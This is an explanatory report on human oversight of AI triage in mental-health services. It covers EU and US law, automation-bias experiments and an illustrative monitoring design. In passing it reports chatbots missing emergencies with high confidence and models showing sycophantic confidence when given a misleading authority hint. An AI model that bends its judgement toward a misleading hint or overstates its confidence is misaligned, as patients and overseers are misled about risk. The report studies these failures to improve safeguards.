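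On their account, the therapist still has causal power, because an unattractive option is a real option, but he lacks fitting intentions. That is an odd description of someone who wants to help his patient but fears for his job, since his employer created the conflict. It seems better to treat freedom from penalties as a separate condition, which also makes clear that the employer has to fix the problem. Role conflicts can have the same effect without any penalty. For example, a shift leader may have to check "routine" ratings and also meet a target for seeing urgent patients within four hours. Each time she upgrades a patient to urgent, the target becomes harder to meet.

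Services have good reasons to examine overrides. A therapist who rejects every recommendation may be harming patients too, and Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify one's conduct can make people more attentive. The danger is penalising staff for their override rate without looking at the cases behind it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, also suggests that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if they find the work motivating and satisfying. A nurse has little to motivate her, for example, if she never hears what happened to the people she moved up the queue.

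Many of these services could pass an audit. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe what a checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act might contain: the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. The nurse with 60 scores an hour could tick all three. The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and count how many wrong outputs they notice and correct. This gives much better evidence, but it requires expertise that small providers seldom have, and a service might have to repeat the test whenever the software or staff changed. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using the test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

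### When a score counts as the decision

EU data-protection law has distinguished real from token human involvement since 2018, so services face the question even before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Such decisions can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case.

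Under guidelines that the EU's national data-protection regulators finalised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If a single click by a nurse meant that a decision was no longer "solely" automated, the article would protect hardly anyone. The oversight must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines don't set a minimum time, but nobody can consider all the relevant data about 60 people in an hour. The United Kingdom, where the NHS chatbots operate, put a similar test into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it.

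In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA for details, but the company explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, however, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every instance. The Court also warned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it.

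Article 22 applies most clearly to the patients a triage tool rates lowest, because those it flags as urgent soon talk to a person. The regulators' guidelines list access to health services among the things that can make a decision significant. If software sends someone to a self-help page and no clinician looks at the case, the decision is solely automated in the ordinary sense, even without SCHUFA. A service could plausibly argue that it made no decision about patients who stayed in the queue if everyone gets an answer within minutes, but much less plausibly if "routine" means a wait of several weeks.

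The SCHUFA ruling matters more if a clinician signs off each score, but it is unclear whether it applies in that situation. The ruling is about contracts, whereas a public clinic usually treats patients under a statutory duty. The Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't seem to depend on a contract, though, so the ruling could extend to healthcare. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organisations. If a hospital runs the tool and employs the clinician, the patient can ask the hospital about both the score and the decision, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. A judge might then treat the score as a preparatory step and ask only whether the clinician's review was real.

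The Court also did not define "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement between clinicians and the tool is not enough to show whether they draw strongly on it. One service might confirm 97 scores out of 100 because its nurses read every message and found the tool to be right, while another might confirm just as many without anyone reading the messages. Better evidence would be how often staff opened the patient's record before confirming a score, and what they did when the tool was wrong.

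If Article 22 does apply, the service would need either a suitable law or the patient's explicit consent, which has to be freely given. A person in crisis who can only accept automated sorting or wait longer for help has little choice. It would often be simpler for the service to make sure that a clinician really decides.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. His argument is about public bodies, and its steps are roughly these:

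1. Many policies let governments use algorithms for important decisions on condition that a person oversees the results.
2. The condition protects people only if overseers can find and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The overseer's presence still reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies adopt faulty tools with less scrutiny than the tools deserve.
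5. When a tool harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green concludes that oversight rules create a false sense of security and legitimise tools whose basic faults nobody has fixed.

Green's survey of 41 policy documents from around the world supports the first step of his argument, and the second is hard to dispute. The third depends on what "reliably" means. In the dermatology and nursing experiments, clinicians resisted wrong advice between half and two-thirds of the time. Green is right if a policy counts on overseers to catch nearly every error, but his evidence doesn't show that overseers catch too few errors to be worth having.

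The fourth step is the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have rejected without an overseer to point to. In at least one suggestive example from mental health, NICE's committee judged the NHS intake chatbots to be low-risk partly because a professional makes the clinical judgement, although it might have reached the same view anyway. How far Green's objection applies also depends on the law. The AI Act requires accuracy and risk management as well as oversight, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't escape the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR is more exposed to the objection because adding a person can turn a forbidden decision into a permitted one, which makes the regulators' refusal to accept token involvement more important.

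Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, whereas the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame, despite having had limited control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for such a moment.

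The nurse with 60 scores an hour is in a similar position. If a patient whom the tool rated as routine dies, the log will show her name and the minute in which she confirmed the rating. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. On this view, the nurse wasn't responsible for missing the danger, because she had no time to learn what was in the message, but a manager who knew the pace and could have changed it may have been. They caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ from theirs, so a court could still find her liable.

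### The case for keeping a human check

Green opposes both letting software decide alone and banning it from government. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Under this proposal, a public crisis service would have to publish how its staff and its tool performed together before launching the tool. This would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't apply to private clinics unless lawmakers extended it to them. But it would stop a service from citing its clinicians as a safeguard without having tested them.

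An imperfect check can still save lives. By the earlier rough estimate, clinicians who read the messages of 55 under-triaged people in an emergency would correct 27 to 36 of the ratings. Without the clinicians, all 55 people would stay at the wrong level, though this does not justify buying a poor tool. A clinician can also gather facts that the software lacks and may recognise a case unlike any in the training data. A patient who thinks the decision is wrong can argue with her.

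Clinicians also reject some correct ratings, and each review takes time they could spend with patients. The benefits of review also depend on the conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe. A nurse who can't read the messages she confirms adds nothing by confirming them, and the service would do better to let her spend those hours talking to people in the queue. Green's argument is therefore strongest against a human check that exists only so the service can say it has one.

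### Laws on who decides, and on who may disagree

Some American states have begun to regulate the clinician's role directly. Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they remain fully responsible for any use of AI. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. A professional must review and approve any treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that AI produces. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

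Sorting people before treatment may not count as therapy under this law. The definition includes services to diagnose a person's mental health, so a chatbot that infers panic disorder might be covered while one that only ranks a queue might not. The ban on detecting mental states could also block useful warnings about suicide risk. Where the law applies, it clearly prohibits a recommendation that no professional has seen. But it doesn't define an adequate review, so an employer could argue that a nurse who approves 60 recommendations an hour complies with the law.

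California considered both approaches in 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which keeps certain decisions with licensed professionals, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected those who disagree with the software.

AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever software informs a patient's care. The text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, covers AI that aids decisions about the timing of care as well as diagnosis and treatment, so it applies to triage. It also bans AI from independently performing clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people, and from directing unlicensed staff to perform them. This could affect telephone triage in which clerical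 staff follow a script, as at Kaiser, if AI generates the script and the law reserves the task for clinicians. The law professor Robin Feldman told Romeo that in California a licensed professional must already decide what level of care a patient needs.

The bill was stricter in April. It would have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output, and that a professional actually exercised independent judgement before approving a decision, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that lawmakers replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", reduced the duty to "reasonable steps", and finally deleted the ban on decisions based solely on the output. The nurse with 60 scores an hour has the ability to exercise judgement about any one of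 them, but she can't do so for all of them. The April wording would have given her a much better argument that her employer was breaking the law.

AB 2575 addressed therapists' fear of overriding the software. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against workers who provide direct patient care solely for overriding the software or solely for relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's procedures, except any that required them to defer to the software. Those who suffered retaliation could have complained to California's Labor Commissioner.

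The bill also addressed the problem Elish describes. If a patient sued over harm from a clinical AI system, its developer or the hospital that deployed it could not have argued that a clinician's failure to override the output broke the chain of legal responsibility. National Nurses United (2026), the union behind the bill, said this would stop companies from using health workers as scapegoats. But defendants could still have presented evidence that the clinician was partly at fault, and the rule didn't apply to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians themselves.

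The California Hospital Association opposed the bill because it feared the bill would undermine useful software, Romeo reports. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also criticised it. He wanted to leave room for safe experiments, with oversight, and not lock in the status quo. Newsom gave another reason for his veto, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. A clause in the bill was meant to prevent this by stating that the Commissioner need not rule on whether a worker met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed it had dismissed a therapist for a dangerous override, it is hard to see how the Commissioner could have judged the claim without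 some view of whether the override was dangerous. Newsom didn't discuss the liability rule in his message, so his opinion of it is unknown.

Newsom vetoed a third bill on the same day, SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental-health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic reports that he found the restrictions too broad, including the requirement to directly approve routine screening results. He had a point, since a duty to approve every routine result could easily create more jobs like that of the nurse with 60 scores an hour. According to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for that year, and both bills they lost would have protected healthcare workers.

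The table compares what these laws, the AI Act and the GDPR guidelines require for each condition.

| | AI Act | GDPR guidelines | Illinois | AB 1979 | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Overseer can understand the system and interpret its output | Reviewer considers all relevant data | Professional reviews recommendations | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Time | At most implied by "support" | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
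| Competence | Required | Required | Licence | Licence | Existing professional duties |
| Power | Can override, reverse or stop | Authority to change the decision | Approval needed | Keeps the ability to use own judgement | Rules requiring deference don't count |
| Freedom from penalties | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | At most implied by "independent" | No retaliation for an override or for reliance |

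None of them sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Even AB 2575, which would have stopped an employer from punishing the nurse solely for changing a score, would have let the employer set a pace of 60 an hour and discipline her for falling behind because she read the messages.

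## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

The AI Act and the American state laws leave each service to work out how to keep overseers from confirming wrong ratings. Training and explanations are the usual safeguards, but doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice, and an explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. Changing what clinicians see, and when they see it, looks more promising, but researchers have tested most of these changes outside mental health, and each fails to prevent some errors.

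### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

A year after testing those doctors in 2025, Qazi and colleagues tried an inexpensive remedy, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and the researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six.

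The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a "nudge", a change to the screen that steers people without limiting their choices. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also had its own accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light.

Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produced a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour of the light. Under the registered plan for the nudge trial, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

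Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that partly wrong suggestions caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The nudge needs only a few extra model queries and a glance from the doctor.

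The confidence interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small. The score covers all six cases, including the three with good advice. If the nudge made no difference to those three, it raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. But an orange or green light may have led some doctors to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored, and that part of the gain would not come from reduced over-reliance. Because every doctor in the nudge group saw both the accuracy figure and the lights, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

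The accuracy figure alone might have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which warnings reduced people's tendency to adopt an AI system's biases. This gives mild support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness. But a general warning applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help a nurse identify which ratings are wrong.

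### When the confidence signal is wrong

Errors were easier for the lights to flag in the trial than they would be in a crisis service, because the researchers had inserted them and none of the three models had made them. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own advice, and the other two models might miss the same errors. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, seven chatbots missed the same emergency, all with high confidence.

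Averaging can also hide useful disagreement between the models. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models rate a recommendation 95%, 95% and 55%. The average is about 82%, so the light is orange, although one rating is little better than even odds. For triage, it might be safer to let the lowest rating set the colour, though this would produce more red lights.

Other research gives reasons to distrust a model's stated confidence. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that when a case came with a misleading hint from an apparent authority, the models' average confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A referral letter that calls a suicidal patient "low risk" could have the same effect. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave patients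 from unfamiliar contexts the same confidence score as textbook cases.

A wrong signal can do more harm than no signal. In an invented example, a triage tool rates 100 emergencies too low, and a nurse working without signal lights would correct 65 of the ratings. With the lights, she corrects 85% of the ratings marked red as doubtful and 35% of those with a reassuring light. If 80 of the 100 are marked red, she corrects 75, which is 10 more than without the lights. If only 60 are marked red, she corrects 65, the same as before, but among the 40 people with a reassuring light she corrects 14 ratings instead of 26. A service could measure its own figures before turning the lights on.

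Showing uncertainty doesn't always change behaviour. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants were shown the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. They did not do significantly better than participants who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

That experiment mainly tested "cognitive forcing", arranging a task so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a similar-tasting replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms: people had to answer first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

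When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw only its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing versions. Forcing raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. None of the three forms of forcing worked significantly better than the others.

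Over all the questions, however, forcing made almost no difference: people got 57% right with it and 56% without it. This implies that forcing made them somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. On the full task, including the replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong, so a service can't assume that its most tired or least interested staff will benefit.

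Requiring clinicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's has had mixed results in clinical tests. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results immediately, while others had to record their own findings first. Those who recorded their findings first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds after seeing its results. They took no longer than the others, which surprised the researchers.

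The radiologists were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That would be a loss in psychiatry, where a second opinion is often the only check. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but they revised their answers readily, and their helpful changes outnumbered the harmful ones by nearly five to one. The difference may have to do with the tools, since the dermatology tool cited its sources, whereas the radiologists saw only a yes or no and a confidence score.

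Fogliato and colleagues found that seeing the AI's results first had little influence on critical or life-threatening findings. Similarly, a nurse might be hard to mislead about an obvious overdose. But the emergencies that chatbots missed were less obvious, and answering before seeing the AI's results doesn't help if the clinician would have misjudged the case anyway or never opens the patient's message.

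### A flag instead of an instruction

The wording of advice can matter as much as its timing. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, using calls to an invented mental-health crisis line. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whom to send, not how urgently. For each of eight men in crisis, they chose between medical help and the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random.

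Without AI, neither group of participants called the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The researchers then trained a language model to be biased against Black and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short sentences. When the model's output was an instruction ("you should call for police help"), clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the same model only flagged a call for "risk of violence", neither difference was statistically significant. However, the confidence interval for the odds ratio for Black men ran from 0.76 to 1.65, so a moderate bias remains possible.

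Replacing recommendations with flags also reduces the influence of good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation to call the police raised clinicians' odds of doing so by a factor of 2.74, while a flag raised them by a factor of only 1.57. Clinicians at Vanderbilt mostly ignored a quiet notice of elevated suicide risk, so a crisis service that softens its alerts may find that staff overlook them. Flags also don't help when the model misses an emergency, because that person's case isn't flagged.

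### Withholding advice the tool is likely to get wrong

A tool could withhold its output on cases it handles badly. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. They judged three cases without AI and then six with an AI that gave a score for each cause. For about half of the clinicians, the screen left out the AI's wrong scores and showed the message "the model defers to you".

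For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong scores. Hiding those scores recovered part of the loss. But when a message appeared instead, clinicians withheld needed treatment significantly more often than those working without AI, particularly if they had never used AI in their practice. They seem to have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it gave no information either way.

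In triage, the equivalent error would be to treat an unrated message as routine, so withholding a rating might cause the mistake it is meant to prevent. A service could avoid this by sending every unrated message straight to a person, ahead of messages rated routine.

The experiment tested withholding under favourable conditions, because Jabbour and colleagues knew the right diagnoses and used them to decide which scores to hide, including a few correct ones to make the filter imperfect. A tool in clinical use has to detect its likely errors without knowing the right diagnosis. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases, some of which experts considered too incomplete to diagnose. Although the instructions allowed the models to abstain, most gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the incomplete cases, and Google's Gemma-3-27B did so in over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B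 abstained more often, but it also did so in nearly 60% of the cases that contained enough information. Both are small models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### A second independent reader

None of these trials had a second clinician read each case. If two clinicians each recognise 65 of 100 emergencies that the tool rated too low, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them would recognise about 88. Their mistakes are probably related, though, because some messages are hard for everyone. If each clinician recognises 90% of an easier half and 40% of a harder half, the combined total falls to about 82.

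A second reading works only if the second reader doesn't know what the first decided, and neither should know the tool's rating. Otherwise they may share the task as Skitka's pairs of students did, and those pairs missed no fewer events than students working alone. The service also needs a rule for disagreements, which will be common, since two clinicians disagreed on 37% of Weilnhammer and colleagues' cases. Following the more urgent opinion is safest for the patient. But if each reader wrongly upgrades 10% of routine cases, two independent readers together wrongly upgrade up to 19%. The service also pays for twice as much reading.

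The second check could also come from a different source of information. Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026) suggests that hospitals may identify more people at near-term risk by combining a standard suicide questionnaire for every patient with a machine-learning model than by using either alone. The model may flag a patient who denies suicidal thoughts but has a worrying medical history, while the questionnaire may identify someone who has no such history but answers honestly. Neither helps with a first-time patient who conceals suicidal thoughts.

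### Planted cases and samples of low-ranked patients

To check whether overseers catch mistakes, a service can plant wrong ratings in a test environment, as the Spanish agency AESIA recommends, and count how many they correct. On a live crisis line, a planted message would take up time that a real person needs.

A service can use the tool's known weaknesses to choose which test cases to plant. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of 60 medical cases, each presented under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. In borderline cases, the chatbot's advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. Its crisis messages appeared more often for people who described no particular method of suicide than for people who did. The test did not include a human overseer, but a crisis service could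 adapt it by planting a message in which a mother says her son is only being dramatic.

Results from planted cases probably overstate how well nurses do, because the nurses know that someone may be testing them. Planted cases also cover only mistakes that the test's designers thought of. A regular review of real patients whom the tool ranked low can reveal other mistakes.

Missed emergencies are too rare for such a review to rescue many people. It is more useful for measuring errors over many months, which requires a random sample. A service can add a targeted sample, such as everyone who writes again within a week or mentions not eating. That sample will probably turn up more mistakes per hour of reading, but it can't show how common mistakes are among all low-ranked patients.

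### Checklists, tests and the missing pass mark

An auditor could check a service's oversight arrangements against a list based on Article 14, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list could be extended indefinitely. Besides training and a stop button, it could specify the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift, and each added item could be made more detailed. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether to repeat it only when there is evidence of a problem.

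Planting cases with known errors is one way to test whether overseers catch the system's mistakes. Tests can also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation, to show which helps people catch more mistakes. But the results may not carry over to another setting, and reliable conclusions often require several studies. Langer and colleagues worry that small organisations may hesitate to use AI if they can't tell what compliance requires.

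A test also needs a pass mark, and nobody has set one for triage. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, which may eventually help. Until then, a service might require nurses to correct 90% of planted errors, but it would have to explain why 85% is too low. It is easier to defend a requirement that nurses using the tool miss no more emergencies than they did before its launch, and no more than the tool would miss on its own. The first comparison requires figures from before the launch, which many services never collected.

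Chance makes small tests unreliable. Suppose each nurse gets 20 cases with planted errors and has to correct 18 to pass. A nurse who corrects 90% of such errors on average will fail about one time in three, and a nurse who corrects only 80% will pass about one time in five. Pooling all the nurses' results gives a more stable figure and better fits the test's purpose, which is to find out whether the service's arrangement works.

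The test also needs right answers, so a large majority of experts should agree on each planted case. This excludes ambiguous cases, which may well be the ones overseers get wrong most often. The service should write down its pass mark before the test because, as Langer and colleagues warn, an organisation can justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible one.

### An illustrative design for a crisis-chat service

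The following design combines several of these measures. It is an illustration, not a legal standard, and its numbers are invented. A crisis-chat service receives 10,000 opening messages every four weeks, about 15 an hour, and 100 of them come from people in an emergency. Its AI tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, as in the earlier example, so it flags 90 of the emergencies and 990 other people, and leaves 8,920 people unflagged.

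A counsellor answers flagged people immediately. Only someone who has spoken with a flagged person may lower that person's urgency.

A psychiatric nurse reads every opening message within 15 minutes, without seeing the triage tool's rating, and records her own. If she thinks the person is in danger, she moves them to the front of the queue and doesn't have to justify it. The tool can't send anyone to a self-help page until she has read their message. She reads the flagged messages too, because if she saw only the unflagged ones, she would already know how the tool had rated them.

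If the tool's confidence is low, or if other models disagree with it, the message moves up the nurse's reading list. High confidence doesn't change the order or appear on her screen, so it can't falsely reassure her.

At two minutes a message, the reading takes about 333 hours every four weeks, or half of each hour around the clock. Flagged messages take 36 of those hours. No nurse reads more than 20 messages an hour, and a colleague joins her when more arrive. The limit is there because time pressure can change how people use advice. Studies disagree about the direction, but neither change is good for patients. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that time pressure made them rely more on the AI. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing how psychologists work with AI, cites research in which physicians under strain rejected more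 of the AI's advice.

On the next working day, a psychiatrist who has seen neither rating reads 15 randomly chosen conversations with people whom both the tool and the nurse considered non-urgent. That makes 300 every four weeks. If one of these people seems to be in danger, the service phones them the same day, so it has to collect a phone number at the start of the chat.

Every three months, each of the service's nurses spends three hours reading 60 messages at the normal pace in a copy of the queue. Five of each nurse's messages are planted emergencies that the tool has rated as routine, which makes 60 planted cases across the 12 nurses.

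If the nurse recognises 80% of emergencies and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, she finds eight of the ten that it missed. The service then catches 98 of the 100. It logs these figures:

| Figure | Source | Expected result | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Unflagged people whom the nurse moves up | 300 of 8,920 (3.4%) | Read the cases behind any sudden change |
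| Emergencies the tool didn't flag | Nurse's finds that a counsellor confirms | About 2 a week | Suspend the tool at 6 in a week |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | Planted cases the nurses correct | 48 of 60 | Below 40, a second nurse reads every message until a new test goes better |
| Missed emergencies in the sample | Psychiatrist's review | Usually none in 300 | Investigate the first one; suspend the tool at two in four weeks |

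The log also records when a nurse asks a colleague for a second opinion. *SimClinician* treats deferring a decision as a separate response from accepting or overriding the advice. Having to answer first may make nurses ask for second opinions less often, as it did with the veterinary radiologists.

The service would seldom suspend a tool that works as expected, because chance alone would bring it to the limit of six unflagged emergencies in only about one week in 60. If an update cut the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 45%, the nurses would find about 11 unflagged emergencies a week, and the service would almost certainly (96%) suspend the tool within a week. A smaller decline would take longer to notice, because at 70% sensitivity the chance of reaching the limit in any one week is only a little over half.

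The psychiatrist's sample can reveal emergencies that both the nurse and the tool overlook, which the nurses' finds can't, but it does so slowly. If there were two such people among the 8,620 whom nobody moved up, a sample of 300 would have a 7% chance of including at least one of them. If there were 20, the chance would be about 50%. If a year of samples turned up none, the service could be fairly confident that it was overlooking no more than about seven people in each four-week period.

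If the service suspended the tool, nurses could still sort the queue because they already rate every message themselves. The service could order people by the nurses' ratings, with a delay of up to 15 minutes, and the daily reading keeps the nurses in practice. These safeguards require a little over two full-time posts for the reading, plus the psychiatrist's time and the tests. A service that can't afford them could have nurses read only the messages of people the tool would send away. This would take fewer staff, but the service would find out much later if the tool began to miss emergencies.

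The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because a low rate can mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who had been wrong adopted the tool's right answer 77% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time when they didn't. Apparent support also led physicians to give up more of their own right answers. The first effect helps patients and the second harms them, but both would lower the override rate.

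Suppose the nurses in the crisis service move up 90 of the 8,920 unflagged people, about 1%, and eight of the 90 turn out to be emergencies. If the tool missed ten emergencies, the nurses found most of them. But if an update has made the tool miss 55 and the nurses now only skim the messages, they might also find eight, and the log would look the same. The planted cases would show the difference because, at the same detection rates, the nurses should correct about 48 of the 60 in the first situation and about nine in the second.
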